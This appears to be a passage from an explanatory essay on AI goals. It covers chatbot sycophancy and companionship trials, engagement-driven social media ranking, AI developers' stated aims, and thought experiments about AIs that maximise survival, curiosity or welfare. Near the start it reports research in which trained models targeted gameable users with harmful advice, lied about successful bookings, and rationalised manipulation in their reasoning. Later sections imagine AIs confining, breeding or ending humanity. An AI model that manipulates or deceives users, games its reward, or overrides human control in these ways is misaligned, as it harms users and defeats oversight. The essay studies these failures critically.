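This is less surprising given how the rewards add up. Suppose every user gives +1 to an answer they like and −1 to one they dislike. Giving everyone good advice then earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while encouraging everyone earns −0.96. Telling users apart and giving each what they reward earns 1. The extra 0.04 is small, but it gives a system that pursues the highest score an incentive to target the 2%, and the average user would notice no difference.

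Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language also detected little. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the differences disappeared when 2% of users were gameable. Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as 75% of the data, improved the benchmark scores but reduced the harm only slightly. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking case, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and became more likely to nudge people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

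When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer checking it for bad intentions would often have found what looked like concern for the user's well-being.

The study's main limitation is that nobody knows how many real people give feedback like this. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so they built in the weakness that the model exploited. They point to Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human ratings led models to mislead their raters, though on factual and programming questions where less was at stake. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the harmful behaviour.

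The training was also far from the relentless maximisation that the thought experiments assume, because it rewarded the model for one or two exchanges at a time. When the researchers tried to reward it over as many as ten steps, training became unstable, and the model did not become much more harmful. It therefore had little chance to learn the long-term strategies that Carroll and colleagues' theory of influenceable preferences predicts for an AI that plans far ahead. Better training methods could remove this limit, and Williams and colleagues expect that manipulation would then become more effective.

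### A month with a friendly chatbot

Most of these results concern a single conversation. A chatbot that people use every day might do them more good or more harm than one conversation suggests. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to versions of a chatbot that differed in how much they tried to form a relationship with the user. They created these versions by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it, in an amount they call λ. At λ = 1 the chatbot was very warm, made jokes and claimed to have feelings and experiences. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 the model was unchanged. People talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about British politics.

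The table compares people whose chatbot sought a relationship and people whose chatbot avoided one. All but the last two rows are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
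| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the sessions, and it increased faster among people with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, which Berridge distinguishes in the brain.

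The comparison is suggestive, but "wanting" here means reported sadness, not the compulsive pursuit seen in Olds's rats. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be an ordinary reaction to saying goodbye. Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment by what people did, giving them the option of spending extra time on a farewell message. About 44% chose to, but people with warm chatbots weren't significantly more likely to do so than people with cold ones.

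Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their feelings toward the chatbot changed. About 45% came to like and want it more, while 23% wanted it more but liked it less. The researchers call the second pattern a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one leads to one extra case of this pattern. That means roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot show it, compared with 21% of people with a cold one, so most of those in the warm group who showed it would probably have done so with a cold chatbot too. For people who had a warm chatbot and also talked about personal matters, the researchers estimate one extra case for every 11.

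The health results are the most relevant to a happiness goal. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month and warmth brought no measurable improvement in their emotional health. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health excludes a difference of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. An AI that scored itself on how people felt at the end of each chat would count warmth as a success, while one that scored their emotional health after a month would find no benefit. But the warm chatbots did no measurable harm to health either, and the trial lasted only a month, with at most about three hours of conversation per person.

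People liked the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) more than the warmest one, and grew more attached to it. An AI that maximised approval would therefore not necessarily become as affectionate as possible, but it would stop at the level of warmth that pleased people most. After the April update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But in this trial, waiting until the twentieth session to ask for ratings would have reduced the advantage of the warm versions without removing it.

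Chatbots may also change the preferences that developers later measure. A month with a warm chatbot made people modestly more interested in AI companions, whereas a single session had no such effect a month later. A company that asked these people whether they wanted warmer chatbots would partly be measuring its own product's effect on them.

### Loneliness and time spent

The evidence on loneliness is more mixed. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week were less lonely after each session than before it. On most days they were also less lonely than people in a control group. But loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, so the study is better evidence of short-term relief than of lasting change. Short-term relief may still be very valuable to a lonely person.

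For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but also spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

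Some results from the random assignments complicate the idea that human-like chatbots make people dependent. After allowing for time spent, people with either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. These effects were small, at most about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for dependence, and they shrank or reversed among heavier users. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics of their own choice, but also less dependent. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, personal conversations made people rely on the chatbot more. The results may conflict because the two trials compared personal topics with different alternatives and asked different questions, but the conflict is still a reason to be cautious about both.

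People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and this finding attracts the most concern. But the trial didn't assign anyone to be a heavy user. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, which would produce the same correlation even if the chatbot helped him. The figures are adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened to them afterwards. People also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, so the trial provides little evidence about those who spend whole evenings with one.

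### Attention and stated preferences

Social media platforms have been training systems on people's behaviour for longer than chatbot companies have. If someone replies to a post or lingers on it, the platform takes this as a sign that they want to see more like it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this assumption against what people say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each post, with the two sets mixed together.

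The posts that Twitter's ranking picked were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. Its political posts were more hostile towards the other side by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than with posts in chronological order. People can therefore spend more time on a system without getting more of what they say they want.

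Readers reported more happiness with this ranking, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three to fall, because a platform wants people to return. When the researchers ranked the same posts by what people said they wanted to see instead of by clicks, anger and hostility fell, but people may also have seen more posts that they already agreed with. That would be a problem much like the one Cheng and colleagues found in chatbots. The study measured reactions to individual posts, so it can't show how months of either ranking would affect people's lives.

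### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares whether people leave having done what they came for and does not measure success by clicks or time spent. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI had changed how it used feedback after the April update and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It also introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. When users ask whether to break up with a boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help them think it through instead of giving an answer.

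In the same statement, OpenAI says it also measures success by whether people return every day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It hopes that people who benefit will subscribe. Return visits are a better measure than time spent, since a person who gets quick, accurate help may well come back. But Cheng and colleagues' participants also said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that flattered them, and a count of visits can't distinguish between these two reasons for returning.

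Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a constitution in January 2026 describing how it wants them to behave. It wants Claude to consider users' long-term well-being as well as their immediate wishes, to avoid flattery, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. This standard is close to the endorsement rule for Nora's taste in novels, and it has the same difficulty if a chatbot has helped shape what its users endorse.

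A written policy doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when it released the April update. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block a launch over such problems even when users' ratings looked good. In April, it had mistakenly let those ratings outweigh its testers' doubts.

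Outside researchers have checked how models behave, but mostly before these commitments could have had much effect. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they seek a relationship with the user. The scores rose by almost a point a year on a scale from 1 to 10, though this kind of warmth isn't harmful in itself. The typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at λ = 0.28, so a developer could make it warmer before people began to like it less.

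Neither this check nor Cheng and colleagues' comparison of 11 models shows whether a company's users are better off. To find out, a company could randomly give people different versions of its chatbot for six months, include a group that uses no chatbot, and then ask everyone about their sleep, friendships and mood. Companies already run small trials of new versions before launch, but they usually judge the versions by what users do and say inside the product.

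## Survival as the only goal

A chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by flattering someone, but flattery does nothing to keep a species alive. This is part of the appeal of giving a powerful AI only the survival goal. The best case for doing so runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive.
2. This wish changes little over time.
3. It is easier to check whether humanity survives than whether people are happy.
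4. An AI that only keeps humanity alive leaves people to decide how to live.
5. So survival is a safer goal for a very powerful AI than happiness or the satisfaction of preferences.

### A wish that most people share

Most people presumably want humanity to survive, but not everyone does. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes AI researcher Hugo de Garis's distinction between "Terrans" and "Cosmists". Terrans think humanity's survival matters more than anything else. Cosmists ask why anyone should regret our disappearance if the AIs that replace us are more intelligent, more creative and perhaps kinder. A Cosmist might well prefer future D, with its trillion digital minds and no humans.

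The economist Jakub Growiec thinks such views cannot be what humanity as a whole wants, meaning what people would want if they knew far more and could coordinate perfectly. He accepts that nobody can work this out in full, but he holds that it will always include humanity's continued existence and control over its own future. His reason is that people everywhere try to control their surroundings, starting with staying alive.

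It is doubtful that individuals' desire to survive extends to the species, since a man who takes great care of his health may not mind what happens in ten thousand years. Nearly everyone also wants to breathe, but that doesn't make breathing a suitable sole goal for an AI. If Growiec is right that people will always want control, that is a reason to reject survival as the only goal, because an AI could keep people alive in a guarded enclosure while taking that control away. He suspects that even a bloodless and apparently pleasant takeover would turn out badly for this reason.

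The wish for survival seems steadier than a taste in novels, and an AI with this goal would gain nothing by making Nora easier to please. But the group people want to survive has changed. Growiec describes how concern spread from a band or tribe of at most about 150 people to villages, nations and, for many people today, everyone. The AI would also have a reason to change any preference that affected survival. If most young people decided against having children, it could try to change their minds.

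### Checking that humanity will survive

An AI with the survival goal has to choose between actions by their effect on the chance that humans exist centuries from now. Nobody can observe that chance, though anyone can check that humanity exists today without using a ten-point happiness scale.

The AI also cannot learn much from experience. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with about 95% confidence that its probability per trial is below 3/*n*. To confirm in this way that the risk of extinction is below 0.001% per century, the figure for future C, the AI would have to observe 300,000 centuries without an extinction. It would have to rely instead on models of pandemics, wars and rival AIs, and its developers could hardly check whether those models were right. If the goal were happiness, people could at least complain when the AI made mistakes.

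The claim that a survival goal leaves people to decide how to live is even weaker, because an AI with only that goal has no reason to respect their choices, even if it has no reason to impose a way of life on them for its own sake.

### The AI Nanny

Nobody seems to have seriously proposed a pure survival maximiser, but some proposals are close to it in spirit. Goertzel, an AI researcher, wrote in 2011 that humanity might need an "AI Nanny" to protect it from its own technology while it worked out how to build something better. The Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a huge number of robots. It would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, though Goertzel suggests this might mean as far above us as we are above apes. Its goals would include:

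- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water, housing and the like
- preventing technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- avoiding actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand
- listening to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals
- not changing its goals, and not rapidly increasing its own intelligence
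- handing over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

The Nanny's duties to end disease and scarcity concern welfare, so it is not a pure survival design. The handover also sets it apart. If handing over carried a 1% risk of extinction and another century under the Nanny carried a 0.001% risk, an AI with only the survival goal would put off the handover every time the question came up. Goertzel wants the handover because he thinks a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. It would not return control to people, because the new ruler would be another AI.

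His argument starts from the claims that nobody can halt technological progress, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever greater damage, and that people will be less and less able to watch for it. He adds that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could improve itself without limit and reliably remain friendly. He may be right about the engineering, but the politics are harder. He accepts that either someone would have to impose the Nanny on everybody else or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now. Governments that could agree to put a machine in charge of the world might also be able to agree to restrict the most dangerous technologies themselves.

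The ban on actions that most people would oppose is the main protection against future C. It would do less to protect an unpopular minority whom everyone else was happy to see locked up, and it depends on the Nanny's own prediction of what people would oppose. Goertzel calls it a "strong inhibition", and a system that picks whatever best serves all its goals together might override an inhibition if doing so served its other goals well enough. When he considers what happens if someone finds a fatal flaw after the launch, his whole answer is "Oops." He concedes that nobody could specify the goals perfectly, and that the Nanny might misunderstand even the instruction to listen.

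### One task for a superintelligence

Alexey Turchin doubts that people have stable values for an AI to learn, and he suggests avoiding most of the problem. He thinks less powerful systems could do nearly everything people want from AI. An aligned superintelligence would be needed mainly to stop others from building unsafe ones, he argues, though achieving human immortality would also require a superintelligence. A developer who accepted this would not need to define happiness or decide how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

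An AI that minimised the chance that anyone ever builds an unsafe AI would do best if no people were left. The task therefore needs a condition that people survive. It also needs limits on what the AI may do to them, because every competent programmer is a possible threat. An AI that could only report dangerous projects to a court would be more like an inspector than a ruler. Most of the safety would then come from the limits on its powers, which developers would still have to get right.

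Turchin (2021) describes a fuller minimum in *Message to Any Future AI*, which offers a future AI hints about "minimal benevolence". The AI should prevent human death and extinction, preserve civilisation, and prevent unbearable suffering. Within those limits people may do what they want, and the AI should not rewrite their minds against their will. Since preventing death comes before freedom, an AI that applied the hints literally might ban mountaineering. Turchin calls these hints rather than rules partly because he expects any exact list to go wrong.

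### The last fraction of a percent

Many ways of making extinction less likely are harmless. An AI with the survival goal would look out for asteroids, develop vaccines and store food, and few people would object. The difficulty comes when it has done all this and some risk remains. Suppose it can then add further measures one at a time:

| Measure | Chance of surviving the century | Gain in percentage points |
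|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | – |
| Close every laboratory that could create a new pathogen | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| Watch everyone at all times | 99.99% | 0.09 |
| Confine everyone | 99.999% | 0.009 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Each measure restricts people more than the one before and adds a tenth as much to the chance of survival. Someone who cared about both survival and freedom might accept closing the laboratories and reject the rest. The AI would stop there too if its function subtracted half a percentage point for each restriction. Because survival is its only goal, it subtracts nothing and ends up confining everyone, as in future C.

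A survival maximiser would ban activities even when the risk was small. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, though calculations made this look extremely unlikely. Many people would have welcomed an AI that insisted on more calculations. But a survival maximiser would also forbid an experiment with a one in a billion chance of disaster, however much people might learn from it. It would make an exception for research that reduced other risks by more than it added, and it could do that research itself and keep the results secret.

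### Enclosures, breeding and frozen embryos

Williamson's humanoids take away kitchen knives to keep each person safe. A survival maximiser has no concern for individuals. It would let a woman cut her finger, or kill her, if this made the species slightly safer.

A large population can even make extinction more likely. Suppose each person has a one in a trillion chance per century of causing human extinction, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. Ten billion people then create a risk of about 1%, while ten thousand create a risk of one in a hundred million. If small groups can do ever greater damage, as Goertzel claims, the AI would therefore have a reason to reduce the population and to select those who remain for obedience.

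A single enclosure would be risky, because a fire or an epidemic could destroy it. If the AI built three, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given century, the chance that all three failed in that century would be one in a million. It might put one of them on Mars. The AI would still decide who lived in each place and what they were allowed to build, even though spreading out over several planets may sound much freer than living in a bunker.

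All the enclosures would depend on the AI. If it broke down, people who had never grown food or repaired an air filter would die, so an AI that doubted its own reliability would have a reason to keep some people skilled and independent. This is probably the best argument that a survival maximiser would leave anybody free. However, this argument weakens as the AI becomes more confident in its reliability, and skilled, independent people are also the most likely to try to switch it off.

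If people free to choose had too few children to replace themselves, the AI could also require them to have more and decide who had them with whom. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a similar case. It imagines an AI that values symmetry and considers humans very symmetrical. Such an AI would do better by cloning the most symmetrical person, or engineering new ones, and storing them with as few resources as possible. The supplement compares this with poultry farming, where breeders have produced some chickens with breasts so large that they cannot walk.

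The comparison applies to survival at least as well as to symmetry. If survival is the only goal, chickens are doing extremely well, because they vastly outnumber any wild bird species and farmers will not let them die out while people want eggs.

If frozen embryos count as human, the AI could even do without living people. Embryos need little more than cold storage and protection, and unlike living people, they can't start a war. If only living people count, an AI with the goal that humans exist on 1 January 3000 could still let everyone die and grow a few people from embryos shortly before that date. Developers could rule this out by requiring that humans exist at every moment until then, but that rule would still permit the enclosure.

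### What counts as humanity

In the same article, Goertzel says he hopes that after his Nanny there will be many copies of himself, some remaining much as he is now but never dying, and others gradually merging with AI minds. He wants the same for anyone who would like it, and wants others to be free to stay as they are. De Garis's third group, the "Cyborgists", also expect people to merge with their technology, though de Garis doubts that the human part of such a mind would matter for long.

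A survival goal needs a definition that settles whether such beings are human, and each definition gives the AI a different cheap solution:

| What counts as survival | A cheap way to secure it |
|---|---|
| At least one living human at all times | Grow one person after another from stored cells, with a few spares |
| A breeding population of unaltered humans | Confine one and forbid any enhancement |
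| Any descendants of humans, however altered | Redesign people to be hardy and obedient |
| Minds copied from humans onto computers | Store the copies and hardly ever run them |

A strict definition would make the AI stop Goertzel from becoming what he wants to be, while a loose one would let it make similar changes to people who refuse them. If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy* gives an example of the second danger. People who want to protect nature might still prefer a botfly that did not hurt its host, and an AI with a similar wish to preserve us might produce a new breed of humans without music or loneliness. Whether our species would then have survived or been replaced is partly a matter of definition. Consent seems to matter more than biology, since few people would say that a woman who freely chose a better memory had stopped being human. But a goal of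 survival alone sets no conditions on how people live, so it would not require the AI to get their consent.

Developers would also have to say how long humanity should last. An AI that maximised the chance of survival until 2200 would have no reason to prevent an extinction in 2201. "For ever" causes a different problem. If the risk per century stays at some fixed level *r*, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is

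(1 − *r*)ⁿ

This approaches zero as *n* grows, however small *r* is, so futures A, B and C all have no chance of lasting for ever. Humanity can survive for ever only if the risk keeps falling quickly enough. If it starts at 1% and halves every century, for example, the chance of surviving for ever is about 98%. An AI with this goal would have to keep finding new ways to reduce the risk.

Scoring the expected length of human history avoids the tie but can make the AI reckless. Future C lasts 100,000 centuries on average. Suppose the AI could instead gamble on a dangerous plan to settle other stars, with a 99% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance that humanity lasts 100 million centuries. The gamble yields a million centuries on average, ten times as much as C, so the AI would take it. An AI that maximised the chance of surviving the next century would reject it, though both AIs can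 fairly be described as aiming at survival.

### Survival as a minimum

Most of these results come from making survival as likely as possible. Developers could instead set a threshold, so that the AI has done enough once the risk is low enough. Or they could make survival a constraint, which limits what the AI may do in pursuit of some other goal. Applied to the four futures, the options compare as follows:

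| Role of survival | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximand | Make the risk as low as possible | C |
| Strict threshold | Reach a risk of at most 0.5% per century | B or C, with no preference |
| Looser threshold | Reach a risk of at most 1% per century | A, B or C, with no preference |
| Constraint | Maximise total human happiness, but keep the risk at or below 1% per century | B |

A threshold removes the pressure to choose C but gives the AI no reason to avoid it. If A is only just safe enough, a slightly stricter threshold rules it out, and someone has to decide how much freedom to give up to cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The AI also cannot be certain that it has met the threshold. If its task is to make as sure as possible that the risk is below 1%, it will keep adding restrictions to remove its remaining doubt, which makes it a maximiser again.

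With a constraint, the result depends mostly on the other goal. An AI with the happiness goal would choose B from the remaining futures, and an AI with a different goal might choose A. But the constraint rules out D, which an AI that maximised the happiness of all minds would otherwise choose.

Developers must also decide which risks the constraint covers. Suppose a government is secretly developing a virus that raises the risk of extinction to 3%. If the AI must keep the total risk below 1%, it has to find and stop the project, which means watching governments and probably everyone else. If the AI only has to avoid adding to the risk, it can leave people alone, but then it does nothing about the dangers that led Goertzel to propose a Nanny.

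Turchin gives a good reason for some such limit. He tells his imagined reader that an AI that leaves humanity alive can reverse that decision later, whereas extinction is irreversible. Developers who are unsure what goal to give an AI are in a similar position, because almost any other mistake leaves someone who might correct it. But keeping ten thousand people in an enclosure would be enough to avoid extinction, and those people could not correct anything. The argument therefore supports protecting people's power to correct mistakes as well as their existence.

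### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk has suggested that an AI might preserve humanity without having survival as its goal. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He thinks such an AI would preserve humanity because humanity is interesting, much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He prefers this to programming morality into an AI, because people would first have to ask whose morality to use.

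In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that biologists also find fruit flies interesting, but their interest does little to benefit the flies. A curious AI might keep people in tanks and experiment on them, or make half of them happy and half miserable to compare the two groups. It might also learn all it wanted to know about happy people and move on to something else. Alexander expects it would scan everyone, get rid of their bodies, and run simulations, many too crude to contain anything like a person.

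Musk gave a more detailed version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to exist, so it will want intelligence to spread and last, and that it will also want to see what becomes of humanity. When Patel pointed out that people study the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread, Musk answered that humans have at least set aside protected areas for them.

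Patel also asked why an AI would find us more interesting than whatever it could make out of us. Musk's comparison with rocks does not answer this, because a powerful AI could use the same matter to make a million new kinds of mind. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same objection and adds that an AI valuing us as relics might preserve only our brains, or a digital record of how our atoms were arranged.

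Musk's better reply is that an AI would give up little by keeping humanity. Eliminating people would gain it only a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike, and it would lose the chance to see how people develop. An AI that wanted to know what free people would do next would also have a reason not to interfere, as an anthropologist tries not to disturb the village she is studying. But it might need only one village of free people for that purpose, and could use everyone else for experiments. Giving up little to keep humanity protects people's freedom only if the AI wants them to live freely at least a little more than it wants whatever else it could do with them.

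Being good at finding the truth does not make an AI care about people. Patel noted that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so an AI could be rigorous about physics and still do terrible things to people. Musk said that scientists trapped in such a system need not believe in it. That may excuse some of the physicists, but it gives no reason to expect a rigorous AI to treat people well. Musk called his expectations probabilities, not certainties, and said he did not think humans would control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

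Training an AI to be curious could also go wrong in the way Yudkowsky feared training for smiles would. In Alexander's example, an AI explores jungles and distant moons and passes every test, but it has learned to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is, which is easiest if the solar system is empty. Alexander thinks Musk would do better with an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be curious, and if it began dissecting people, he could tell it to stop.

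## When maximising welfare conflicts with human survival

An AI whose only goal is human survival might keep ten thousand people in an enclosure regardless of how they felt. An AI whose only goal is welfare can fail in the opposite way, by letting humanity disappear if that would increase happiness or reduce suffering. Total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being across all sentient beings, favours filling the world with beings more capable of happiness than humans. The goal of minimising suffering favours a world with no sentient beings, because nobody would be there to suffer.

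### Utility monsters and digital minds

In the book that introduced the experience machine, Nozick also imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Suppose a village has 100 loaves. Each villager gets 10 points of well-being from her first loaf, 5 from her second and almost nothing from a third, while a monster gets 20 points from every loaf. Total well-being is highest when the monster eats all the bread and the villagers starve. Nozick thought this counted against utilitarianism.

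Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human one, but he pointed out in 1984 that large numbers have a similar effect. A million modestly happy beings can outweigh a village as easily as one ecstatic monster can. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could outdo us in both ways. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", since "monster" is a rude name for someone who may one day exist. They list nine ways in which digital minds could qualify, including these:

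- They could be cheap to keep. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
- They could multiply quickly, because copying software takes far less time than raising a child.
- They could feel more intense pleasure. A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, and no single meal can gain it nearly as much, so evolution had reason to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers would not have to copy this imbalance.
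- They could have wants that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist.

Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. But running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the hardware, at least at first, so speed does little to increase the total well-being a given amount of hardware can produce. It mainly lets one existing mind benefit from more wealth than a single human could make use of.

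Replacing happiness with preferences would not solve the problem. An AI that maximised satisfied preferences, whoever had them, could mass-produce minds whose only wish was for fourteen stars. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could also exceed us in knowledge, achievement and friendship, which are common items in objective list theories. Their conclusion therefore depends much less on which theory of well-being is right than on whether digital minds can have well-being at all.

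*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate efficient individuals with large groups. They define super-beneficiaries as individuals who use resources better than any human, but rapid copying makes a group larger without making any member more efficient. The distinction makes no difference to a total utilitarian, who only adds up welfare, but it matters to someone who thinks that many small benefits can never outweigh one person's life. She could reject the combined claims of many ordinary digital minds, but not the claim of a single mind with an enormous amount at stake.

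Shulman and Bostrom write that if super-beneficiaries already exist, simple utilitarianism implies that we should give them everything and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. Many other views lead to a milder version of the problem. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds qualify for it. As they multiply, the payment shrinks until it can keep a digital mind running but cannot feed a person. Digital minds would also outvote humans in every election. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025) finds a similar pattern in three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. All three endorse principles that invite a drastic downgrading of human interests, but then settle for fairly conservative policies.

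Developers could block this by giving the AI the goal of *human* happiness, which is why the happiness maximiser in the four futures picked B over D. A total utilitarian would call the restriction arbitrary. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and they consider a principle that gives two beings with the same abilities and experiences the same moral status, whatever they are made of. One possible defence of the restriction is that we may put members of our own community first, as states do with their citizens, though a digital assistant who has worked with a family for years may belong to the family's community more than a stranger on the other side of the world does.

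### Ten-thousandths for humanity

Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise that gives digital super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans the other 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary people might consider it more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically richer.

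The figure for humans depends on how quickly people run out of uses for wealth. Suppose the world becomes 10²⁰ times richer, and each tenfold increase in wealth improves human life by the same amount. If people kept all the wealth, they would get twenty such improvements. A share of 0.01% would give them sixteen, or 80% of the possible gain, and the world would need to become 10⁴⁰ times richer for the same share to give them 90%. If people instead reach a point where they have everything they could want, they might lose almost nothing from the compromise.

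A total utilitarian maximiser would still reject the compromise, because it scores 0.01% worse than letting humanity die out. Shulman and Bostrom's reasons for accepting it are not part of the goal of maximising welfare. They argue that the compromise hedges against utilitarianism being wrong, respects the fact that people hold different moral views, and avoids a fight. Developers would have to build such reasons into the AI deliberately.

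The arrangement would also have to last once digital minds outnumbered people and thought faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it. They acknowledge that it may be wrong to engineer people's preferences to ensure their consent. The same worry arose when Maya's trainers left her wanting only what she had.

How humans are replaced also matters. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander says he could imagine leaving the galaxy to AIs that were conscious, existed as distinct individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy. He then imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens may be more advanced than we are and have hopes and dreams like ours, but almost anyone would fight them. He concludes that the basic rights to life, liberty and property come before the question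 of whose minds are better, and that he would be most willing to accept successors who did not want to replace us by force. A welfare maximiser would object to force only because of the welfare it destroys, and a short war would destroy little compared with the welfare of a trillion happy lives.

### A world with nobody to suffer

In 1945 the philosopher Karl Popper suggested that relieving suffering is morally more urgent than increasing happiness. R. N. Smart replied in the journal *Mind* in 1958 by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone who lives will suffer at some point, even if only from toothache, so if the ruler's duty is to minimise suffering, he ought to use the weapon.

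*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes ideas that make a suffering-focused goal more attractive. One is that no amount of pleasure for some people can make up for the torture of others. Another, found in Epicurean and Buddhist traditions, is that happiness is the absence of suffering, and pleasure seems good because it briefly drives out craving and discomfort. If that is true, an empty world lacks nothing, since it contains no suffering and nobody who could miss the pleasure.

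A goal that merely gives extra weight to suffering can lead to the same place. Suppose a typical life contains 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and the AI counts each unit of suffering *k* times. The life then scores

100 − 10*k*

This is negative when *k*, the weight on suffering, is above 10. An AI that counted suffering twelve times would prefer that nobody were born, while one that counted it three times would prefer more such lives. Both the weight and the estimate of how much people suffer therefore have to be right.

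Pearce hopes to abolish suffering while keeping people alive, but an AI that only minimised suffering would reject his plan as too risky. Even with a 99.9% chance of success, the plan would leave some expected suffering, while painlessly destroying the world would leave none. A human who wants only to minimise suffering can add a rule against killing, or reply that plots to destroy the world usually cause misery and fail. But a powerful AI might succeed, and it could end humanity without breaking the rule by preventing births. Simon Knutsson argues in a paper on the world destruction argument that traditional utilitarians face a similar objection, because their theory would favour killing everyone if happier beings could take their place.

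The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, gives the argument to a machine. Anti-natalism is the view that bringing new beings into existence is wrong. As Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, describes the scenario, people build the AI to help them think about ethics, and it comes to understand their minds and values better than they do. Its reasoning, with an unstated step filled in, is roughly this:

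1. No being can suffer from its own non-existence.
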